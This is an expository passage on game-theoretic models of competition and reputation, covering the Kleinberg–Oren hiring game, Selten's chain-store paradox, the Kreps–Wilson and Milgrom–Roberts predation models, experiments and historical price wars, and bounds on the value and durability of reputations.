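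Berry and Fristedt report that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin had already studied this kind of problem in 1956 for a fixed number of equally weighted plays, as in the hiring game. A later and more famous method, due to Gittins, gives each machine a score, and the gambler always plays the machine with the highest score. But this method requires an endless game with steady discounting, and *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) points out that Gittins's result doesn't carry over to a fixed number of plays.

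Kleinberg and Oren prove that a department that competes for a star and wins her will compete for the next season's star too. Similarly, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) recounts Berry's 1972 proof that a gambler who makes the best choice of machine and wins should play the same machine again.

The comparison with a gambler no longer holds when the laggard can take the lead. In the game with two seasons, level records and q = 0.6, a gambler who tosses the coin first expects 1/2 × (1 + 2/3) + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1.133. Taking the certain payment twice gives 1.2, so the gambler should play safe. Department B, with the same odds, should compete because it expects 1.3. After a first success, B gets the second star for certain because A gives way, whereas the gambler still has only a two-in-three chance of heads.

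B's odds decline while it plays safe. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) offers a closer match in this respect, a "restless" bandit in which taking the safe option makes the risky one worse. In that model, too, at least one optimal strategy never returns to the risky option after leaving it.

### When a win doesn't improve next season's odds

Under the Tullock rule, a win improves the laggard's odds in the next contest and narrows its gap to the leader. Kleinberg and Oren also analyze a variant without the first effect, in which the laggard wins a contested star with a fixed probability p, below 1/2, however far behind it is. They assume that p is less than q, since otherwise the departments would compete forever. When records are level, A counts as the leader, as before.

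Now only the gap between the two records matters. Each contest narrows it by one with probability p and widens it by one with probability 1 − p. If competition never stopped, a laggard that is d stars behind would catch up at some point with probability (p/(1 − p))^d. Kleinberg and Oren again suppose that B hires every later star if it catches up, and they find that it quits when

(p/(1 − p))^d × [(k − 1)(1 − q) + 1] < q − p

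Take 1,000 seasons, p = 0.3 and q = 0.5. The bracket is 500.5 and the right-hand side is 0.2, so d has to be more than 9.24, and a gap of 10 is enough to end the competition. (Their lemma, as printed, contains the logarithm of p − q, which is negative. It should be q − p. The lemma also rounds the bound up a little, to 10.05.)

The gap widens by 1 − 2p per contest on average, so if the departments start with equal records, it takes at most d/(1 − 2p) contests on average to reach d, which here is 10/0.4 = 25. Each contest wastes a candidate worth 0.5, so the departments lose at most 12.5 on average out of a possible 1,500, and the performance ratio is at least 0.99. As the number of seasons grows, the ratio approaches 1 for every p below q. Under the Tullock rule, with q = 0.3 and p = 0.2, it approaches only 0.908.

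Kleinberg and Oren present the variant as a way to isolate the long-range prospect of becoming the leader. That prospect can keep a laggard competing for a while, but under either rule it wears off after on the order of ln k contests. A laggard will compete forever only if its odds make each season's contest worth more than q by itself. Early luck can give it such odds under the Tullock rule, but the fixed rule with p < q excludes them. So part of the difference between the two results comes from assuming p < q, and not from the value of improving one's odds.

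The result that one side quits with probability 2q also depends on using the plain Tullock rule, under which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined reputation. At 3–1, the laggard wins 25% of contests, so its share stays the same on average. If the rule squares each side's strength, the same laggard wins only 10% of the time and its share tends to shrink. Jiang and colleagues report that for any power above 1, one side wins all but a finite number of rounds. The laggard should then give up sooner or later, however poor the weaker candidate is. With a power of 1/2, the laggard at 3–1 wins about 37% of the time, so its share tends to recover, and equally able rivals keep returning to a tie. In a long game with q below 1/2, the laggard should therefore keep competing.

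### Other models with strategic players

An ordinary urn model has no players, but later work has added them in several ways. *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game* (2017) has the model closest to the hiring game. Two individuals meet over a resource, and each either fights or yields. Wealth raises the chance of winning a fight, according to a version of Tullock's function, and the loser loses some wealth. When the two are far apart in wealth, the only equilibrium of an encounter is for the richer to fight and the poorer to yield. The poorer one yields because of the odds in that encounter, without considering later ones.

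In *Infection-Curing Games over Polya Contagion Networks* (2019), one player tries to spread an infection through a network of linked urns and the other tries to contain it. Each chooses where to add balls, within a budget. A follow-up, *Initialization and Curing Policies for Polya Contagion Networks* (2020), proves that when exposure is measured one step ahead, this kind of game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use their whole budgets. Neither player can leave the contest for a lesser prize, as department B can.

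*Trading and wealth evolution in the Proof of Stake protocol* (2023) applies the urn to cryptocurrencies in which a participant's chance of adding the next block of transactions, and earning the reward for it, is proportional to the coins they hold. Without trading, the participants' shares settle at random values, as in Pólya's urn. The paper then allows trading and works out how participants should trade. A participant who can buy coins has a way to catch up that the hiring model doesn't offer.

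A similar feedback arises between firms that learn from their customers. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017), in *Competing bandits*, model two learning algorithms that compete for users, each improving only when a user chooses it. *Competing Bandits* (2020) later simulated such rivalries and found that the average path of a firm's reputation score didn't explain who won, partly because some algorithms usually ended up with either a high score or a low one. Averages are just as uninformative in Pólya's urn, because from a 1–1 start each department's expected share is one half after any number of contests, even though one of them may be winning nearly all the stars.

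### More departments, uneven years and fading reputations

Kleinberg and Oren would like to see their work extended to more than two firms and to candidates who differ from year to year. They report only that their methods look promising for both.

With three equal departments that all pursue the same star, the urn has three colours. Each department's long-run share then falls below 0.3 with probability 0.51, compared with a probability of 0.3 when there are two departments, so more of them would probably give up. But if two departments give up on the star, they may compete with each other for the second candidate, and then neither is guaranteed the payoff q.

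The result that concession is permanent would no longer hold if the candidates' values varied from year to year. Suppose B trails 3–1 with two seasons left, and the weaker candidate is worth 0.6 this year and 0.1 next year. B should settle this year and compete next year, for an expected total of 0.8, against 0.5 from competing in both years. Next year, at 4–1, its one-in-five chance of the star is worth 0.2, more than the 0.1 from settling.

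The model also counts every star forever, although a department's great hires of forty years ago may no longer impress anyone. Whether fading would help the laggard depends on what fades. If both reputations lose a tenth of their value each season and a win still adds 1, the combined reputation settles at 10. A laggard with a share of 0.3 then moves to 0.37 if it wins and 0.27 if it loses. These steps don't shrink over time, whereas the steps in the urn do, so the share can't settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Eventually one department would hold nearly all of the combined reputation, and the laggard's chance of being that department equals its current share. If some part of each reputation never fades, such as the appeal of the city, the laggard's odds can't drop to zero and the lead may change hands repeatedly.

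A record fades most sharply when a single defeat wipes it out. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses a contest in which the prize goes to the first player to win K battles in a row. The leader's incentive to win the next battle, relative to the laggard's, grows with each consecutive win. Yet the laggard never gives up completely, however long the leader's run, provided that the leader still needs many more wins. One upset in this contest ends the leader's run and puts the laggard ahead, whereas a department that leads 30–10 and loses a contest is still ahead 30–11.

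## A chain store and its would-be rivals

Hiring a star improves a department's odds of hiring the next one. But a chain store that ruins a new competitor in one town gains no such advantage in the next, where its costs are the same and it faces someone else. Yet people in business often expect a price war in one market to keep rivals out of others. The economist Frederic Scherer called this a "demonstration effect", and game theorists found it surprisingly hard to explain.

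### Selten's twenty towns

Reinhard Selten set out the difficulty in 1978 with a story about a chain store that has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor opens a shop, the chain store can share the market or start a price war.

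| What happens in a town | Competitor's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The competitor enters and the store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

In the last town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market and gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get by fighting. The twentieth competitor knows this and enters. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep the twentieth competitor out, so the store has no reason to fight there either, and the nineteenth competitor enters too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40.

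The store could instead threaten to fight everyone except the last three competitors. If the first 17 believed it and stayed out, the store would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of the 17 entered and the store fought them all, it would earn 41. This conflict between backward induction and common sense is the chain-store paradox. Selten thought the induction was correct but expected well-informed people to disregard it, and he developed a theory in which people decide by routine or imagination as well as by reasoning.

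The induction argument does not allow competitors to learn from experience. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that a competitor who accepts the argument will expect the store to share the market even after watching it fight in every previous town.

If the series of towns were endless, there would be no last round and so no paradox. If the store is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which it would fight any entrant, so nobody enters. But there is also one in which it never fights and everybody enters, and Milgrom and Roberts show that there can be uncountably many others, so the theory would no longer predict a particular outcome.

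Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed a different solution in which each player assigns its own probabilities to everyone's later moves and then works backward, as in a one-player decision problem. A store that expected competitors to extrapolate from its past behaviour would then fight the early ones. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on an assumption about how competitors respond to a fight, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

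### A small doubt about the store

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the induction but changed what the competitors know. In their model, a competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the store shares the market, and b − 1 if it enters and the store fights, where b is between 0 and 1. The store gets a if nobody enters, 0 if it shares the market, and −1 if it fights, where a is more than 1. Selten's payoffs fit this pattern, with a = 3/2 and b = 1/2, if we subtract 1 from the competitors' payoffs and 2 from the store's, then halve the results.

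Kreps and Wilson call a store with these payoffs weak. They add a small probability δ (not a discount factor here) that the store is strong, meaning it gets 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing. Its costs may be lower than outsiders suppose, or its owner may enjoy being tough. A strong store always fights, so it behaves like a commitment type. The store knows its own type, but the competitors only assign a probability p to its being strong, and p starts at δ.

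A fight lowers a competitor's payoff by 1 compared with sharing, so the average payoff from entering is b minus the chance of a fight. A competitor should therefore enter if the chance of a fight is below b.

In the last town, only a strong store fights. The chance of a fight is p, and the competitor enters if p is below b.

Now go back one town and suppose that p is below b there too. In equilibrium, a weak store fights at random, just often enough for a fight to raise the last competitor's belief to exactly b. If it always fought, a fight would reveal nothing, and the store would lose 1 without keeping the last competitor out. It can't be an equilibrium for a weak store never to fight either, because a fight would then convince the last competitor that the store was strong, and the weak store would gain a, which is more than the 1 it lost by fighting. When the last competitor's belief is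 b, it is indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/a. A fight therefore brings the weak store a × 1/a = 1 on average, which equals the cost of fighting.

By Bayes' rule, a fight raises the belief from p to b if the total chance of a fight, counting both types of store, is p/b. The competitor in the second-last town therefore enters if p/b is below b, which means that p is below b². One town earlier, a fight has to raise the belief to b², so the chance of a fight is p/b² and the competitor enters if p is below b³. The general rules, with n towns left including the current one, are:

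- The competitor stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below bⁿ. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
- A weak store fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it fights with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹), which is zero in the last town.
- A fight raises the belief to bⁿ⁻¹, unless the belief was already that high. If the store shares, the belief falls to zero for good and every later competitor enters.

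### One chance in ten, and one in a thousand

Take b = 1/2 and δ = 1/10. While nobody enters, the competitors learn nothing and the belief stays at 1/10.

| Towns left | Entry threshold, bⁿ | Chance of a fight | Expected payoff from entering | Competitor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/32 or less | 100% | −0.5 | Stays out |
| 4 | 1/16 | 80% | −0.3 | Stays out |
| 3 | 1/8 | 40% | 0.1 | Enters |

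When the competitor with three towns left enters, a strong store always fights and a weak one fights with probability 1/3. The chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and a fight raises the belief that the store is strong from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. This is the threshold with two towns left, so the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. With a = 3/2, it stays out with probability 2/3. If it enters, a weak store again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises the belief to 1/2. If it stays out, the belief remains at 1/4 and the last competitor enters.

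In Selten's game with 20 towns, the first 17 competitors therefore stay out. In the last three towns, a weak store expects to earn the same as if it shared all three markets. In Selten's original units, its expected total is 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91, the same as for the store whose threat everyone believed. But here the store is willing to carry out the threat, and every competitor has reasoned correctly.

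No rival enters the first 17 towns, so there are no price wars there. The rarity of price wars is therefore poor evidence that threats of them don't deter rivals.

A much smaller doubt also deters entry. With δ = 1/1000, competitors stay out whenever more than ten towns remain, because even a weak store would then be certain to fight. With ten left, the chance of a fight is 51.2%, and the competitor still stays out by a narrow margin. With nine left, the chance is 25.6%, and the competitor enters. When b = 1/2, halving δ exposes only one more town to entry. As the number of towns grows, a weak store's average payoff per town approaches a for any positive δ. If δ is zero, Selten's argument applies and the average is 0.

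### Why the competitor is the one to give way

A competitor has only one town at stake, so its continuation values W, L and S are all zero in the general condition for contesting a prize. It just compares the prize with the risk of a fight. The store also has to consider all the later towns. If it shared the first of 20 towns when δ is 1/10, it would reveal its weakness and lose 16 later monopolies, worth a total of 24 on the scale where a fight means a loss of 1.

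Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium when the store faces a single competitor with repeated chances to enter, so the number of towns doesn't fully explain the result. This competitor also has a long future to consider, but the store already knows the competitor's payoffs, so the competitor can't make itself look tougher by repeatedly entering and enduring price wars. If the store were also unsure about the competitor, each side could try to outlast the other, and the game would become a war of attrition.

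Adding towns gives a competitor a reason to stay out, because the store has more to protect and will fight harder. In the hiring game, by contrast, the weaker department may have a reason to compete for a star when there are more seasons to come.

The store also has to care enough about the future. If its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is 0.4 with Selten's numbers, a weak store shares the first time anyone enters, because even a monopoly in all later towns wouldn't make up for one fight. Competitors then enter whenever p is below b, however many towns remain. If the discount factor is above 1/a, about 0.67 here, the equilibrium already described holds, except that indifferent competitors stay out with a different probability. Between these two thresholds, the main change is more complicated play in the last few towns.

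### Beliefs that don't make sense

Some other sequential equilibria are odd. Suppose there are two towns, b is 1/2 and δ is 2/3, so the store is probably strong. Everyone expects even a strong store to share the first town. If it fought there, the last competitor would lower its probability that the store is strong from 2/3 to 1/4. The last competitor therefore enters after a fight and stays out after sharing. Both types of store then do better to share the first town, so the first competitor enters.

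This is still a sequential equilibrium, because Bayes' rule doesn't apply to a fight that nobody expected. But a strong store likes fighting, so an unexpected fight would more likely come from a strong store than a weak one.

Kreps and Wilson therefore require what they call plausible beliefs. If two histories differ only in that the store fought in some towns in one history and shared those towns in the other, competitors must consider the store at least as likely to be strong after the history with more fights. This rules out the odd equilibrium. Unless δ exactly equals one of the thresholds, all the remaining sequential equilibria lead to the behaviour described by the rules above, though they may differ in what players would do after moves that never occur in equilibrium.

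The result still depends on the kind of doubt the competitors have. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any outcome by choosing the small initial doubt cleverly enough, and they said that nothing in game theory would help with the choice. They objected that Rosenthal's approach needs an ad hoc assumption about how competitors behave, but their own needs one about what competitors suspect.

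### Is a price war too expensive to be rational?

In the early 1980s many economists thought that predation, meaning a price war to drive out a rival, made no business sense. They relied on McGee's arguments that the predator loses money, that a rival who knows the low prices are temporary may wait for them to end, and that if the rival does leave, high prices will attract a new one.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* as Kreps and Wilson's, an ordinary store always earns less by fighting in a town than by sharing it. Competitors don't know how much less, and they allow a small probability ε that the store fights automatically and another small probability that it shares automatically. The store only has to make entry less profitable than whatever the competitor could have done instead, even if it doesn't drive the competitor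 out, and it recovers its losses in other towns.

Their model also gives the largest loss that a store would accept. Let 1 be the extra profit from having a town to itself instead of sharing it, and let ρ be the store's discount factor. Some competitors have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if a price war were certain. Let q be the proportion of these. With a long series of towns ahead, an ordinary store fights if its loss is less than

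ρ(1 − q) / (1 − ρ(1 − q))

With ρ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this comes to 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. The store would give up more than four times a town's monopoly gain to win one price war, because winning protects many later gains. McGee's objection is right for a store with only one town, because it has nothing to gain elsewhere.

Because competitors' alternatives vary, some enter early and test the store, so price wars in this model occur well before the end. A store fights only if its loss from fighting is below a cutoff, which falls as fewer towns remain. Competitors therefore learn more about the store from a late fight than from an early one. Milgrom and Roberts prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium of their game, without requiring that beliefs be plausible.

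They also limit how many competitors will enter against a store that fights every time. Suppose a competitor gets 1 from a shared town and 0 from a price war, and every competitor could get at least 0.75 elsewhere. Then at most four competitors ever enter if ε is one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million, and 14 if it is one in a billion. These limits hold for any number of towns.

Milgrom and Roberts concluded that courts shouldn't dismiss a predation claim on the grounds that predation would be irrational when the accused firm operates in several markets that would-be entrants might regard as similar. American courts had adopted the Areeda–Turner rule, which treats a price as predatory only if it is below cost. Comanor and Frech trace the rule to the view that firms rarely attempt predatory pricing and rarely succeed at it. They would make the rule just one possible line of inquiry.

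### When every competitor knows that the store is weak

Deterrence can work even if no competitor has any doubt about the store. Milgrom and Roberts show this with two towns and three equally likely situations:

- In situation 1, the store is a predator that always fights.
- In situation 2, the store is ordinary, but the last competitor can't tell this from situation 1.
- In situation 3, the store is ordinary and the last competitor knows it.

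The first competitor always knows which situation it is in. An ordinary store knows that it is ordinary but can't tell situation 2 from situation 3, so it doesn't know whether the last competitor also knows. A competitor gets 1 from sharing the market, 0 from a price war and 0.8 from staying out. An ordinary store gets 1 from a monopoly and 0 from sharing, and it loses 0.2 in a price war.

In situation 3, both competitors know that the store is ordinary. If the first competitor enters and the store shares, the last one will enter too, and the store gets nothing. If the store fights, it loses 0.2 but may still keep the last competitor out. In situation 2, the last competitor would think that there was an even chance of facing a predator, so it would expect 0.5 from entering and would prefer the 0.8 from staying out. A fight is therefore worth −0.2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.3 on average to the store, so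 it fights. The first competitor can work this out, so it stays out even though it knows that the store would prefer to share.

Selten's induction requires the store's weakness to be common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson call this a very strong assumption for real life.

### Loans and price wars in the laboratory

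*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the theory with loans instead of shops. One borrower met a series of lenders over eight periods, and each lender saw what had happened before. A lender got 10 for refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid, and −100 if the borrower defaulted. An ordinary borrower got 60 for repaying and 150 for defaulting. The borrower had a small, known probability of being an honest type, who got 60 for repaying and nothing for defaulting.

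The reputation here is for honesty, but the arithmetic is similar. Lending is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or about 79%, which takes the place of b. With eight periods left, the first lender should make the loan if the probability that the borrower is honest is above (11/14)⁸, about 14.5%. An ordinary borrower should repay at first and default more and more often towards the end.

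Participants played the eight-period game many times. Camerer, Ho and Chong later reanalysed the data and described a pattern that became clearer with practice. Lenders made loans in the early periods but rarely in the last two, while borrowers seldom defaulted early and usually defaulted in periods 7 and 8 if they got a loan. This is close to the equilibrium, although borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than it predicts. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by supposing that lenders held a "homemade" belief. On top of the probability that the experimenters had set, lenders seemed to add a 17% chance that the borrower would prefer to repay, which would be enough by itself to justify the first loan.

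The explanation did less well when other researchers changed the payoffs. In this kind of equilibrium, each side randomizes to keep the other indifferent, so a weak store's chance of fighting depends on the competitors' payoff b and not on its own payoff a. Changing a affects only how often indifferent competitors stay out. The theory makes similarly counterintuitive predictions about loans. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically, but not in the predicted direction. Homemade beliefs couldn't explain the shift, and Camerer and Weigelt's estimate of their size didn't match the new data.

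Camerer, Ho and Chong think players may reach roughly the right behaviour more simply. In their model, lenders learn from experience, and most borrowers are "teachers", who repay early on because they foresee how lenders will react. The model correctly predicted 75.8% of choices in data set aside for testing, compared with 72.3% for a version of the equilibrium model that allows for mistakes. The difference is modest, but the equilibrium version needed a homemade belief of 91% to fit the data at all well, and it missed the sharp rise in defaults at the end.

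In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran the chain-store game as an experiment, with one store facing a series of competitors over eight periods. Weak stores often fought every competitor who entered in the early periods, whether or not the experimenters had included some strong stores. Without strong stores, Selten's induction should apply, unless the participants had doubts of their own about one another. The paper also rejects several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and finds important departures from sequential equilibrium more generally. The experiment supports the idea that people fight early to discourage later entry more than it supports the model's exact calculation.

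Choosing between "fight" and "share" is also very different from setting prices in a market. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) consider the experiment too simplified to tell us much about real firms. They describe a classroom experiment with several markets, by Capra and colleagues, in which the established firms only sometimes achieved a monopoly. They judged that researchers still lacked a design that reliably produced predatory pricing.

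In *Hunting Unicorns*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied price cuts that stay above cost. When the experimenters imposed no restrictions, the threat of a price cut after entry deterred competitors, and the monopolist could keep charging a monopoly price. Current American policy did not improve this outcome. A firm that can deter entry this way doesn't have to lose money fighting an entrant, so deterrence alone doesn't show that a reputation for toughness kept competitors out.

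### Tobacco, sugar, coffee and shipping

Critics of the predation story also asked why a firm would fight its rivals when it could buy them. Burns (1986), in *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors*, studied the American Tobacco Company, which was accused of doing both. It took over 43 rivals between 1891 and 1906. Burns estimated that the alleged price wars significantly lowered what the company paid both for the rivals it had attacked and for those that sold out peacefully.

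The peaceful sales match the chain-store model more closely. Those owners accepted a low price without a fight, much as the early competitors in Kreps and Wilson's model take their safe payoff and stay out. Each price war therefore saved the company money on several purchases. We can't infer what the sellers believed from sale prices, though, and they may have feared American Tobacco's wealth as much as its willingness to fight.

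The American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its industry after the formation of the Sugar Trust, also fought price wars, selling below marginal cost. The clearest effect was again to make new entrants and small refiners cheaper to buy. The price wars may also have discouraged rivals from adding capacity later. But the company fought only when fighting was relatively cheap.

Milgrom and Roberts mention a case in which the challenger was a large company. When Procter & Gamble introduced its Folger's coffee in the eastern United States to compete with Maxwell House, fierce price wars broke out in local markets. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that these may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decisions to stop expanding and to stay out of New York City.

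Government studies in Britain and the United States early in the twentieth century found many cases of shipping lines using "fighting ships", vessels that sailed at very low rates to take business from a newcomer. Scott Morton (1997), in *Entry and Predation: British Shipping Cartels 1879–1929*, examined which newcomers the cartels fought with price wars and which they admitted without a conflict. The cartels were more likely to fight newcomers that were smaller or had less money or experience.

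In Kreps and Wilson's model, the store's response depends on its reputation and the number of towns left, and every competitor is equally able to survive a fight. Scott Morton's results fit the "long purse" theory of predation better. In that theory, a rich firm starts a price war because it expects a poorer one to run out of money first. A cartel could still build a reputation by attacking weak newcomers, since those fights are likely to be short. But if everyone knows that it attacks only the weak, a strong newcomer learns little from another such price war about how the cartel will treat it.

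## How much a reputation is worth and how long it lasts

Kreps and Wilson's chain-store equilibrium depends on exact payoffs, a known last town and one particular suspicion about the store. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a lower limit on the value of a reputation without relying on any of these. They only had to count how often a player's opponents could be surprised, without working out how anyone would play.

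### What a binding promise would be worth

A firm sells to a new customer every round. It chooses high or low quality while the customer chooses between a custom-made product and a standard one. Mailath and Samuelson use these payoffs:

| | Customer orders custom | Customer orders standard |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low quality | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

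Low quality always earns the firm 1 more than high quality, and a customer prefers the custom product only if she thinks the chance of high quality is above one half. If they meet just once, the firm supplies low quality, the customer orders the standard product, and each gets 1.

If the firm could publicly bind itself to high quality beforehand, customers would order the custom product and the firm would earn 2. This is the firm's commitment payoff (also called the Stackelberg payoff), the most it could earn by binding itself to one action and letting customers respond as they like. If the firm could instead bind itself to supplying high quality just over half the time, it would earn nearly 2.5, because customers would still order the custom product.

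When the game is repeated, a patient firm whose customers know its motives can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. Suppose instead that customers believe there is a 1/1000 chance that the firm is a commitment type that always supplies high quality. They also know the quality every earlier customer received.

### At most nine doubters

An ordinary firm can copy the commitment type by supplying high quality every time. A customer orders the standard product only if they think the chance of high quality is one half or less. When the firm then supplies high quality, Bayes' rule divides the belief that it is the commitment type by that chance, so the belief at least doubles. The belief never falls while the firm keeps supplying high quality, because the commitment type would do so too.

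Nine doublings take the belief from 1/1000 to 0.512. A tenth would take it above 1, which is impossible, so at most nine customers can order the standard product, however long the game lasts. In general, Wolitzky shows that if the belief starts at μ and customers are persuaded at probability q, at most ln μ / ln q customers can order the standard product. If the belief starts at one in a million and doubles each time, the limit is 19.

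In the worst case, the nine doubters come first. The firm earns 0 from each of them and 2 from everyone afterwards, so with a discount factor of δ its discounted average is 2δ⁹ per round. That is 1.98 when δ is 0.999 and 1.83 when δ is 0.99. Since the firm could choose this strategy, it earns at least this much in any Nash equilibrium. When δ is 0.9, the average is only 0.77, less than the 1 the firm can get by supplying low quality.

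Customers can suspect that the firm is lazy, erratic or one of many other types without changing the count, provided they also consider the right commitment type possible. This partly answers Kreps and Wilson's worry that a theorist could get any outcome by choosing the initial doubt. Customers also don't have to end up believing that the firm is a commitment type, as long as they expect high quality from it.

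### Good profits without good quality

The guarantee covers the firm's profit, not its conduct. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculated the smallest share of the time that a patient player can choose its commitment action in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, that share is one third.

In two thirds of the rounds, the firm supplies high quality half the time, just often enough for customers to order the custom product, and it averages 2.5. In the other third, it supplies low quality, customers order the standard product, and the firm gets 1. Overall, the firm averages 2, the same as if it had always supplied high quality, but customers average 1.33 instead of 3.

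Li and Pei suggest subsidizing the cheaper product, which makes customers more demanding about the expensive one. With a subsidy of 0.2, customers would require a 60% chance of high quality, up from 50%, and the lowest possible frequency of high quality would rise from 33% to 43%.

Customers may also do better with less information. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), they know only the firm's recent actions. A patient firm can still secure its commitment payoff, and if the record is short enough, customers get close to their highest possible payoff in every equilibrium.

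### When customers see only results

Customers often can't observe a firm's effort, only whether the product turned out well. Suppose it turns out well two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort. A good result may now be luck, so it no longer doubles the belief.

Fudenberg and Levine extended their bound in 1992 to cases where customers see only results, and Mailath and Samuelson give a shorter proof due to Gossner. The proof measures the belief's growth in natural logarithms. A belief that starts at 1/1000 can grow by a factor of at most 1,000, which is about 6.9 in logarithms. When customers see effort directly, each doubter accounts for at least 0.69 of that growth, so there can be at most nine doubters. When they see only results, a doubter may account for as little as 0.057 on average, so there can be about 122 doubters on average.

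The firm's guaranteed payoff still approaches 2 as the firm becomes more patient, but more slowly. The guaranteed payoff is 1.76 at a δ of 0.999, and at 0.99 this bound guarantees nothing. Even so, a very patient firm has more to gain from a reputation here, because if customers were certain that the firm was ordinary, the only equilibrium outcome with these odds would be low effort in every round, and the firm would get 1.

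The bound can fail completely if nobody learns anything until customers buy. When customers expect low effort, nobody buys, and the firm has no chance to prove them wrong. A chain store doesn't have this problem, because it wants competitors to stay out. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) studies this kind of censored feedback for a seller who sees the quality of each item, which varies by chance, and decides whether to describe it honestly.

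### Why a reputation wears away

A firm can profit from a reputation and still lose it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a player whose actions others observe only imperfectly can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be an equilibrium if others knew its type. If a firm is ordinary, its customers eventually become almost certain of that.

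When customers are nearly sure that the firm will make a high effort, they blame a single bad result on bad luck. The firm can then save the cost of effort today and lose almost nothing later, so it lets its effort slip now and then. These lapses make bad results slightly more common than they would be with a commitment type, which always makes a high effort, and over enough rounds customers notice the difference.

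The eventual loss of reputation is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, because a firm's total discounted payoff comes mostly from the early rounds. At a δ of 0.99, rounds after the 500th contribute less than 1% of it. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which the firm earns an average payoff above 1.75 yet almost certainly ends up making low effort forever. The loss matters much more to later customers and to anyone studying a firm that has already been trading for decades.

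Some real firms do keep good reputations for a very long time, and theorists have tried several changes to the model to explain this. One is to let the firm's type change, as it might under a new owner. Wolitzky reports a result of Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a firm whose type is redrawn with a small probability each round. If that probability is 1%, the payoff guarantee at any later date is about the same as if the belief had started at 1/100,000 instead of 1/1000. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of that starting belief, the shortfall from the commitment payoff is only two thirds larger.

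Another change limits what customers can see. In a model by Liu, they know only what the firm did in the previous round, and they believe there is at least a 50% chance that it always supplies high quality. An ordinary firm that supplied high quality in the previous round cheats its customer. After cheating, it has a 50% chance of supplying high quality in each round. Once it does, its record is restored and it cheats again. Customers never see enough to find out the firm's type.

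Ekmekci added a ratings agency to the game between the firm and its customers. The agency sees all past results but publishes only the firm's current rating, chosen from a few possible ratings. In one equilibrium, a patient firm expects close to its commitment payoff at every point in the game. Customers punish the firm after a low rating by ordering the standard product, but this rarely happens.

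### Customers who leave after one bad result

Competition can also keep effort high. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) begins with Holmström's argument that a monopolist can't sustain high effort, because customers who are convinced it is good will excuse its failures. But when a firm has rivals, customers will leave it if they think it is even slightly worse than another.

In Hörner's model, good firms choose between high and low effort, while bad firms can only exert low effort. Firms of the same age charge the same price, so customers prefer a firm with no failures to one with a single failure, even if they think both are almost certainly good. The firm that failed therefore loses all its customers. Nobody can then tell it apart from a newcomer, and newcomers expect zero profit, so it loses nothing by closing.

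Hörner illustrates the model with a 70% chance of a good result after high effort and a 35% chance after low effort. Effort costs 0.1, and 5% of newcomers are good. Each good result doubles the odds that a firm is good, and the price rises with its reputation:

| Good results in a row | Chance that the firm is good | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −0.10 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.23 |

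Because the price is negative, a newcomer pays its first customers, which keeps out firms that would take one round's money and disappear. Only about 3% of good firms reach ten good results in a row, although all of them make a high effort every time. A rival can't win customers by cutting its price, because they would take the cut as a sign that it had stopped trying.

Unlike the weaker department in the hiring game, a firm that fails once in Hörner's market has no lesser prize to settle for.

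The equilibrium requires the cost of effort to be low enough, below about 0.165 with these numbers. Hörner also considers firms that keep some customers after a failure by lowering their prices. They then lose less from a failure, so high effort is harder to sustain. In the basic version of the model, even a small cost of switching firms stops the mechanism from working, because customers won't pay it once they are almost equally sure of both firms.

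### When fighting attracts competitors

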